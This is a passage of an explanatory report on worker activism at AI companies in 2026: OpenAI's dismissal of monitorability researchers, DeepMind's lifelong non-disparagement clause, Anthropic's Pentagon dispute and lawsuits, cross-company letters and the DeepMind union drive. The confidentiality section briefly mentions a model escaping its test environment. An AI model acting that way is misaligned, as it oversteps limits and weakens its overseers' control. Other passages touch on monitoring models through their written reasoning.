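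Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could open because she had helped with recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

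Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over how to preserve "monitorability", the ability to detect what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. All three denied leaking information about less monitorable models to The Information, a technology news site.

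Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can want an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to what he passed on. Korbak and his colleagues also wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules during an unprecedented investigation, so he might have broken a rule that was unclear or new. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the rule or described what he shared.

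The letter made no legal claim, and SB 53 would be an awkward basis for one. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, but METR is not among those to whom the law lets them report a danger. They would have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI had punished them for warning their own managers, but they would have to prove the company's motive. Others have faced the same difficulty. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about its chatbot, Grok.

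Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make other staff afraid to talk. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect. They asked OpenAI to honour Altman's September promise of ongoing access for outside evaluators, much like an employee's, to preserve monitorability, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could grant the last request without admitting fault.

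### A lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, used AI to route electricity more efficiently. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and tried to get her team to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to put it on a meeting agenda. Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

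In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Pichai to reject a new Pentagon contract, without success. She stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, then formally resigned on 20 October. She objected to contracts that Google already had. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who had recently quit because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity.

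She also published part of her employment contract, which barred her from criticising the company for life. She told Breese she had been ready for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Liguori looked into other leading AI companies and found no clause as restrictive. OpenAI had asked staff to promise not to criticise it as they left, with their equity at stake, whereas DeepMind's staff had agreed to their clause when they took the job.

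Researchers still at DeepMind then petitioned managers to remove the clause, as The Washington Post reported on 3 November. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The company had begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to "basically intimidate people". That week a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees who criticised Google, and by 1 December Google was looking at amending existing contracts, according to Steinhorn.

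An amendment would give former employees more lasting protection than the 2026 announcement to staff. Google could go back on the announcement, as it withdrew its pledge on weapons after nearly seven years. British law already cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But the conditions are stricter for going to the press than for going to an employer or regulator, and a general opinion that Google should not work for armies might not qualify.

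### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone exploit the same flaw before engineers fix it. Training methods are very valuable to competitors, and leaking them could also make AI more dangerous by helping less careful companies catch up. An employee who discloses such information may be wrong about the danger and can seldom foresee all the consequences.

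The need to protect company secrets does not justify a lifelong ban on criticism. Someone can call a former employer reckless without revealing any secret, and a separate confidentiality clause can protect the secrets. The Right to Warn letter accepts that staff should protect trade secrets when they criticise a company openly. It is harder to protect both secrecy and criticism when the secret is itself the evidence. A researcher who says that a new model's design makes it harder to monitor may be unable to convince anyone without describing the design. Confidential disclosure to a regulator is a reasonable answer, provided the regulator has the power to act on the evidence and staff who can understand it.

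Secrecy can both help and harm candour inside a company. People report failures more frankly when they trust that the reports will stay within the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote, against their own side of the argument, that the leak to The Information had undermined their work on getting companies to agree limits on unmonitorable designs. But they also wrote that sudden dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, so strict enforcement of secrecy can damage candour as well. When a company reacts to leaks by telling fewer people about a problem, fewer people can notice that a proposed solution is wrong.

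Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend when it covers specific technical information, staff can read the rules in advance, and they can take a warning to an outside body. SB 53 meets some of these conditions for some employees.

### What colleagues can add

One person can make a disclosure, but they then bear nearly all the burden, while most of the benefit goes to others. Colleagues can reduce that burden by confirming the facts, contributing to legal fees, or making clear that they will object if the company retaliates. Each step should make the next person more willing to speak. Colleagues who stay can also press for changes after the person who spoke has left.

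This happened at DeepMind, where Liguori's disclosure made the clause public and the researchers who petitioned against it were people Google wanted to keep. She had also taken part in the London staff's union drive before she left, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the organisers. These employees support the union and would like this to be true, but Google did change its position on the clause within weeks. It made no concession on the Pentagon contract, although more than 600 people had signed the petition about it. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, management was much more willing to drop a restriction on speech than to give up business.

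At OpenAI, Wang urged remaining employees to "take a stand" against such dismissals. She had coined the term "pacing" for controlling the speed of AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that used it. The petition was about how fast to build AI and did not commit signers to defending a colleague who lost her job.

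## The Pentagon dispute and letters across companies, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to punish an AI company that refused its terms, and employees of rival companies organised to support the refusal. No government threat to punish Google was reported when it gave up Project Maven in 2018.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what followed on a court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his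 department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February.

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the military must obey the law, but they disagreed about legal uses that Anthropic did not want to support. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A contract for all lawful uses would allow this, but Anthropic's terms probably would not.

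Officials had threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which they said they could use to compel Anthropic to supply its products, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Hegseth chose the label and made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

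The refusal was a decision by Anthropic's management, so it is not an example of workers checking their employer. But it gave workers at other companies two specific limits they could ask their own employers to match.

### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation". A CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) adds that Lin accepted the military should have wide latitude to choose which companies it works with. Under her ruling, the military could drop Anthropic as a supplier but could not punish it for its speech.

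A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to prevent uses that the department thought its contract allowed. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

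On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

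Meanwhile, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements by June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department was close to finishing the switch in September. Even if Anthropic eventually wins in court, other companies may already have taken over the work.

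### Letters and a court brief

Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in the week of Hegseth's deadline. They wrote that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The signers asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company, verified signatures but let signers remain anonymous.

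Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures on the open letter on Thursday afternoon. By Friday there were about 360, more than 300 of them from Google, according to *Industry Rivals Unite* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people, so even a thousand signatures would be about half of one per cent of its workforce. About 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven letter. The share among people who build the models must have been higher, but nobody has published it. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signers did not threaten to resign.

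Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought a mass petition would achieve little. Turner (2026) reasons in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but would care a great deal about losing a few stars. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

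Turner and a few friends wrote a letter asking Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed Anthropic's limits. The New York Times knew of more than 100 signatures, according to The Decoder, and Turner puts the final number at about 250. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of people in any country, but they asked only that Americans be protected because they thought this was more likely to succeed. Turner now regrets giving up the wider demand before any negotiation began.

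Unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued their first joint statement on 27 February. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) reproduces it. The groups asked their employers to reject the Pentagon's terms and to tell workers about contracts with immigration and border agencies, and they called on Congress to pass a law. According to Wilkins's *Thems The Brakes*, the organisations represented more than 700,000 workers. Most of these workers probably belonged to the Communications Workers of America, whose members include telephone and airline staff as well as tech workers. The tech groups therefore had a large ally, but the total is weak evidence of how many engineers agreed with them.

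The court brief had far fewer signers, but they were more prominent. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a statement in a personal capacity supporting the company. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Microsoft filed its own brief. Turner had urged Google's lawyers to file one, but Google did not.

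The brief seems to have added to some Pentagon officials' distrust of Google, which its signers had not asked for. The New York Times reported on 18 March that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the employees' brief had increased their concern. A former official said that some in the administration feared Google might back out again. This account relies on anonymous sources, and Turner, who recruited Dean and several other signers, has an interest in believing it. If the report is right, the Maven protest was still making some officials distrust Google eight years later, and employees had gained a kind of leverage that the formula leaves out, because their protests could make a customer doubt the company before signing a contract.

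### Why one company is not enough

Anthropic was briefly hard to replace. When the dispute began, Claude was the only leading model in classified use, according to the joint statement. But xAI had just agreed to supply its own model, and the groups expected the Pentagon to bring in others quickly. If Google's staff had stopped a Google contract while OpenAI signed one, the main result would have been more business for OpenAI.

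The more companies that can supply a suitable model, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. Suppose there are three such companies, and the staff of each have an even chance of making management refuse. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all three refuse is 12.5 per cent. With eight companies, it falls to 0.4 per cent. A letter across companies is meant to link the outcomes, so that one refusal makes the next more likely.

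Whether such a letter can work depends on what managers want. A public list of signatures at a rival firm can reassure an executive who is willing to refuse a contract as long as competitors do too. But another executive may want the contract most when competitors have turned it down, and would see the same list as a business opportunity. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" assumed that their employers were afraid of standing alone. The letter could also help companies coordinate a refusal, which executives could not easily do themselves because competitors who agree not to supply a customer may break antitrust law.

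In response to the dispute, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. He listed new agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. Not all of them train leading models, but having several suppliers makes the Pentagon much less vulnerable to a revolt at any one of them.

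### What OpenAI's staff gained

The day before the deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, he announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Hvylya. Citing The Atlantic, Hvylya also reported that Altman had already been negotiating his own deal while he voiced support for similar limits.

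OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned. Kalinowski said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

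The clearest gain is surveillance wording, quoted by TechRadar, that covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the kind of data that agencies can otherwise buy from brokers without a warrant. Staff did not win control over how the military uses the models. Altman told them soon afterwards that, according to the Pentagon, OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions".

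It is hard to say how much the staff contributed to the gain. OpenAI sells to hundreds of millions of consumers, so a boycott directly threatens its revenue. By contrast, only one senior departure is known. In the leverage formula, damage to reputation (r) probably contributed more than resignations (n × c). Employees may still have added to r, since their public dissent gave customers a reason to think something was wrong with the agreement.

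### Google's agreement

Google negotiated for two more months. In late April its employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. The OECD's *Google Employees Protest AI Collaboration with U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) reported an early count of more than 560 signatures, and *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use* (Farrant, 2026) reported more than 600.

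This demand went further than Anthropic's limits. Quartz (2026) reports that the signers worried they would have no way of knowing how the military used their work. The Next Web explains that classified networks have no connection to Google's systems, so the company cannot see what users ask a model or what they do with the answers. Google could therefore write a limit into the contract and never find out that someone had broken it.

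Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit. He had spent part of his holiday writing a 25-page alternative. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people not already under investigation, while allowing work such as missile defence. A seven-person panel of senior staff would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one by up to ten days. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two policy executives evaluate the plan. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

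News of Google's agreement with the Pentagon broke at about the same time as the letter. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

| | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
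|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Prohibited | Apparently prohibited in part | "Should not", not binding |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Stated limit, with disputed wording | "Should not" without human oversight, not binding |
| Duty to adjust safety filters at the government's request | Not known | None in the published part | Yes |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought Google's terms were less restrictive than OpenAI's, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. The number of signatures on the letter to Pichai had grown to about a thousand by early May, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

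Google still turned down some weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers have much less to object to when a customer buys general access to a model, without having to say what it is for, than when a project is plainly meant to produce a weapon.

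### The price of refusing the state

The terms of the leverage formula had nearly all moved against Google's staff since 2018.

| Term | Maven, 2018 | Classified AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of the project | $15 million agreed, far more hoped for | Price unknown; access to classified work |
| n, expected departures | About 12 resignations, 4,000 signatures | Two resignations known to Turner, about 1,000 signatures |
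| c, cost of replacing each person | High for AI specialists | Very high for a few stars, lower for most engineers |
| r, damage to reputation | High, as the public face of Maven | Lower, since rivals had already signed |
| p, penalty for refusing | None reported | Possible designation and loss of other government business |

The new penalty probably matters most. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude in all their work, even work unrelated to the Pentagon. He later retreated, but Turner thinks the threat had already made some businesses nervous about buying from Anthropic. Google had more to lose, because it sells cloud services to many of the same customers and was fighting the government in antitrust cases.

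One earlier estimate for Maven put the threshold at 100 departures, each costing $1 million. If management also sees a one-in-five chance that refusing will provoke a punishment costing $10 billion, the expected penalty is $2 billion. The threshold then rises to 2,100 departures, about twice the number of people who signed the letter to Pichai.

Turner's plan was meant to get around this arithmetic. The formula gives everyone the same replacement cost, but if management believed that losing Dean would cost $2.1 billion, his resignation alone would count for as much as 2,100 others. Turner preferred one such person to a group of senior staff because he expected Google to break up a group with retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each. Ten of those would cost $150 million, far less than a $2 billion penalty. The plan's weakness was that it depended entirely on what Dean was willing to do.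 Dean met Turner for lunch in March and is still at Google. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, which is plausible but unproven, since Google might have signed it even if he had.

There was also less outside support than in 2018, when more than 1,000 academics backed Google's staff. Turner was attending the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference when the dispute broke out, and he asked the association to support Anthropic. By his account, its leaders promised on stage to poll the members but never did.

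The penalty deters only those who fear it. Anthropic's management refused under the same threat, showing that a company can survive the designation for at least nine months. But Google's executives could see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal before they made their own decision. Anthropic's lawyers now argue that the appeals court's ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

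### Petitioning the government

In July about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to regulate the industry (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). It is unclear whether the administration replied. The petition had about as many signers as "We Will Not Be Divided", but they came from more companies and addressed the government, not their employers.

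Regulation would solve displacement within the United States, because a law binds companies whether or not their staff protest. Workers seeking a law also do not have to put more pressure on their employer than a customer or a penalty does. But they lose most of their leverage, because legislators do not need to recruit researchers and have no reason to fear that they will resign. A thousand signatures have some influence in Congress as expert testimony, but a thousand people are too few to have much influence as voters.

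Some of the groups behind the February statement had already made a narrower request. On 30 March they asked that Congress, when it renewed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, stop agencies from buying personal data without a warrant. That would have made one of Anthropic's contract terms, at least in part, a rule for everyone.

### Should engineers limit defence policy?

Many people who share the employees' worries about surveillance still think employees have no right to settle the matter. Voters elect a president and a Congress, the president appoints a defence secretary, and laws limit what the armed forces may do. On this view, "all lawful uses" is the democratic standard, and an engineer who wants a stricter one should campaign for it like any other citizen. Altman similarly said in March that it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike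 who is in power. The signers were also not a majority of their colleagues. The power they wanted could serve other causes too. Engineers who opposed aid to Ukraine, for example, could refuse to let its army use their models.

One answer is that refusing to supply something is different from deciding policy, because the government can still buy from someone else or build its own model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, told the conference Turner attended that a company should be able to decline to sell for a particular purpose "without threat of economic destruction". Lin made much the same distinction in the ruling.

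But this answer is most convincing when the Pentagon has other suppliers, which is also when refusing achieves least. If the staff of every leading company had won, the Pentagon could not have bought a leading model without their limits, and a few thousand people would have had something close to a veto. Supporters of action across companies cannot entirely avoid this difficulty, but they can reply that elected politicians could still override such a veto openly, by passing a law or by using the Defense Production Act and defending that choice in court.

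Employees have a better case where the law is out of date. Congress wrote the surveillance statutes before AI could assemble a profile of almost anyone from purchased data, so a use can be lawful without legislators having considered and approved it. Turner's plan tried to account for this by letting Google retire its limits once Congress passed substantial legislation on the same subjects. But the chief scientist and the review panel would have decided whether a law was substantial enough, so unelected experts would still have made the final decision at Google.

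Technical knowledge also gives engineers some authority, though only over part of the dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) quotes a post by Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, in which he wrote that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A model's builders may know better than a minister whether it is reliable enough to select a target. They have no such advantage on surveillance, because the worry there is that the model will work.

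Hassabis has defended Google's position by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that companies need to work with democratic governments. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies need military AI, but replies that Google could have supplied it for some purposes and not for others. Neither man was elected, nor were the executives who agreed to the terms. Voters had no say in the contract, which was confidential and which Google never announced to its own staff. A protest that publicizes the contract's terms can therefore make the decision more democratic, even if the protesters represent only themselves.

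That defence covers open letters, resignations and public refusals, but not an engineer who secretly weakens a model that soldiers rely on. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear something close to that from Anthropic. Someone who refuses openly leaves the government time to find another supplier or change the law, while a saboteur secretly makes the decision for everyone.

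## Union drives at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

By May 2026 about a thousand Google employees had asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but the company had no duty to negotiate with them. Some London researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, want to create such a duty through a union, because British law can make an employer recognise a union it does not want.

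### The campaign at Google DeepMind

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, TIME reported that August. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and the push for a union began that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. By April 2025 about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), the Financial Times reported. Most CWU members work in post and telecoms, but the union has a branch for technology workers.

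Unite, a large general union, and the CWU were already running a joint campaign for Google's other British staff. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* traces it to the 2023 layoffs and to complaints about reorganisations, pay, performance ratings and discipline. DeepMind's organisers chose the same two unions, but their main grievance was who uses the technology they build.

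In early May 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of opinion across the laboratory. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true if the spokesperson meant a vote of all staff.

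The unions asked Google for recognition in a letter they made public on 5 May. The CWU said the workers wanted to stop Israel and the American military from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported that organisers were discussing "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on Gemini and other core products. There is no sign that they have held one.

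Two of the organisers told Steinhorn they had partly modelled the campaign on Serbia's student protest movement, which deliberately had no leader. Google fired known activists in 2019 and 2024, so anonymity is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it harder for undecided colleagues to find out who is asking for their vote.

Google appears to have taken the full ten working days it had to answer the letter. On 19 May it declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, as Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The unions had a strong reason not to refuse, because a union that turns down an employer's timely offer of Acas talks cannot then apply for compulsory recognition.

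The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had sent personnel staff who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that decides union recognition disputes.

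Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 employees in London. The CWU's statement says "over 1,000", which fits both. Google should by now have given the committee a list of everyone in the proposed bargaining unit. The committee tells the unions how many names are on it, so both sides probably know the exact number.

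Steinhorn wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming union election", and organisers expect a ballot within months. But there are no reports that the committee has ordered one, and it has other decisions to make first.

### How British recognition works

*Statutory Recognition*, the official guide for applications made since 30 October 2026, sets out the procedure. The times below are in working days, and the committee can extend most of them.

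| Stage | What has to happen | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The union writes to the employer, naming the group it wants to represent | 10 days to reply |
| Talks | The employer declines but agrees to negotiate | 20 days |
| Acceptance | The committee checks that the employer has at least 21 workers, the union is independent and at least 10 per cent of the group belong to it | 10 days |
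| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree who is in the group, or the committee decides | 20 days to agree, 10 to decide |
| Support | If most of the group are members, the committee normally recognises the union at once; otherwise it calls a ballot | 10 days' notice, then a ballot within 20 |
| Method | The two sides agree how they will negotiate, or the committee imposes a procedure | 30 days to agree, then 20 with the committee's help |

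If every stage after the DeepMind application took its full standard time, the ballot would be held in late February 2027. An early agreement on the bargaining unit would make it earlier, and any extension would delay it.

Winning recognition became much easier for unions in April 2026. Until then, a union had to show that a majority would probably support recognition, usually with a petition, and then win a majority of votes cast that also amounted to at least 40 per cent of the bargaining unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, an official notice, explains that the initial test of majority support and the 40 per cent threshold have gone. In a unit of 1,200, a union now needs 120 members to apply and more yes votes than no votes to win. DeepMind's organisers hope that over half the staff will vote and that most of those will vote yes. In a unit of that size, this could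 take as few as 301 yes votes, whereas the old rule would have required at least 480.

Winning on 301 votes would give the unions the same legal rights as winning on 900, but management would know that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for them. The vote could also fail. Staff at Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, turned down a recognition deal in November (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). If DeepMind's staff vote no, the two unions cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

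Several rules limit how an employer can influence the result. Only people who were in the group on the day of the application can vote, so Google cannot dilute support by hiring. Once the committee accepts an application, it can order an employer to stop threatening or bribing staff, and can recognise the union without a ballot if the employer disobeys. If an employer dismisses a union official to influence the outcome, the committee can recognise the union without first issuing an order. The American labour board had much weaker sanctions available against Google after the dismissals of 2019.

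The definition of the bargaining unit may be the most important decision still to come. The committee must give priority to whether the unit is compatible with effective management, and also considers whether it would be small and fragmented. Google could argue that DeepMind belongs with the rest of its British workforce of more than 7,000, though it has not said publicly that it will. If the committee agreed, the unions would need over 700 members to keep the application alive, and a ballot would include thousands of people who do not work on AI models. The same CWU branch had another dispute over a bargaining unit this autumn. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes how the branch and the firm that employs the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff could not agree on whether managers belonged in the unit, and had to go to a hearing.

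### The right to enter the workplace

Since 30 October 2026 British unions have also had a legal right to seek access to workplaces where they have few or no members. A union may ask to meet, recruit or organise workers, in person or online, but not to organise industrial action, according to the law firm Trowers. The employer has 15 working days to respond. If it does not accept the request in full, the two sides have a further 25 working days to negotiate, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. The union can then take the dispute to the Central Arbitration Committee.

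The government has published model terms that an employer will find hard to resist. CMS's *Trade union access rights* lists weekly visits, five working days' notice before the first visit and two before later ones, and a two-year agreement. The fine for breaking an access agreement can reach £75,000 the first time, £150,000 the second and £500,000 after that, according to *Right of trade unions to access workplaces update*. Google could easily afford any of these fines, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

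Google agreed to let Prospect, a union for professional staff, into its British offices, including the King's Cross headquarters, without waiting for an order. Prospect announced the agreement on 2 November, the first working day after the law took effect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect had made a similar deal with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 people. Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition and gain a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

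This could complicate matters for the CWU and Unite, because the committee must reject an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for even one worker in the proposed unit. Google could have blocked them by voluntarily recognising Prospect, the less confrontational union, for all its British staff before the committee accepted the DeepMind application. But an access agreement falls far short of recognition, and nothing suggests that Google or Prospect is planning this. All three unions also belong to the Trades Union Congress, which has rules against members competing for the same workers.

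### Pay, hours and holidays

If the committee imposes recognition, Google will have to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to discuss more. DeepMind's staff are among the best-paid employees in Britain, and few of them joined the campaign over pay or holidays. When Google turned the unions down in May, it described their request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

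Google is right about what the committee can force it to discuss, but the law lets a company agree to discuss more. The guide says recognition covers the three subjects "and any other matters agreed by the parties", and British law allows bargaining over discipline and how an employer allocates work.

The unions could still get a wider agreement by settling voluntarily with Google, which the two sides can do until shortly before the committee arranges a ballot. The settlement could cover any of these subjects. Google could not end it on its own for three years, although the unions could leave at any time. If it covered a right to refuse work, Google would have to discuss that right but would not have to grant it. Google has little legal reason to agree to this, since it can wait and face a union with a right to discuss only pay, hours and holidays.

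The unions could also win compulsory recognition and then press employers to bargain over more issues, striking as a last resort. British law protects strikes only in a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as working conditions, duties or discipline, so the wording of a demand can matter a great deal. In 1977, BBC technicians planned to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final from reaching South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute and prohibited the action. Lord Denning added that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term saying that members need not work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused.

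DeepMind's organisers have made demands of both kinds. A strike to make Google stop supplying the Israeli army would be much like what the technicians had planned, while a strike for the right to decline such work would be closer to Denning's example. The second strike would still carry some risk, because a judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking for a suitable contract clause.

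If Google conceded a right of refusal, staff would need it in their own contracts. British courts do not normally enforce an agreement between a union and an employer, but they enforce terms that become part of an individual's contract. Google could not then delete the right on its own, the way it deleted its pledge on weapons. The clause would also have to specify who judges whether an objection is ethical, and prevent managers from punishing staff who object through their performance ratings.

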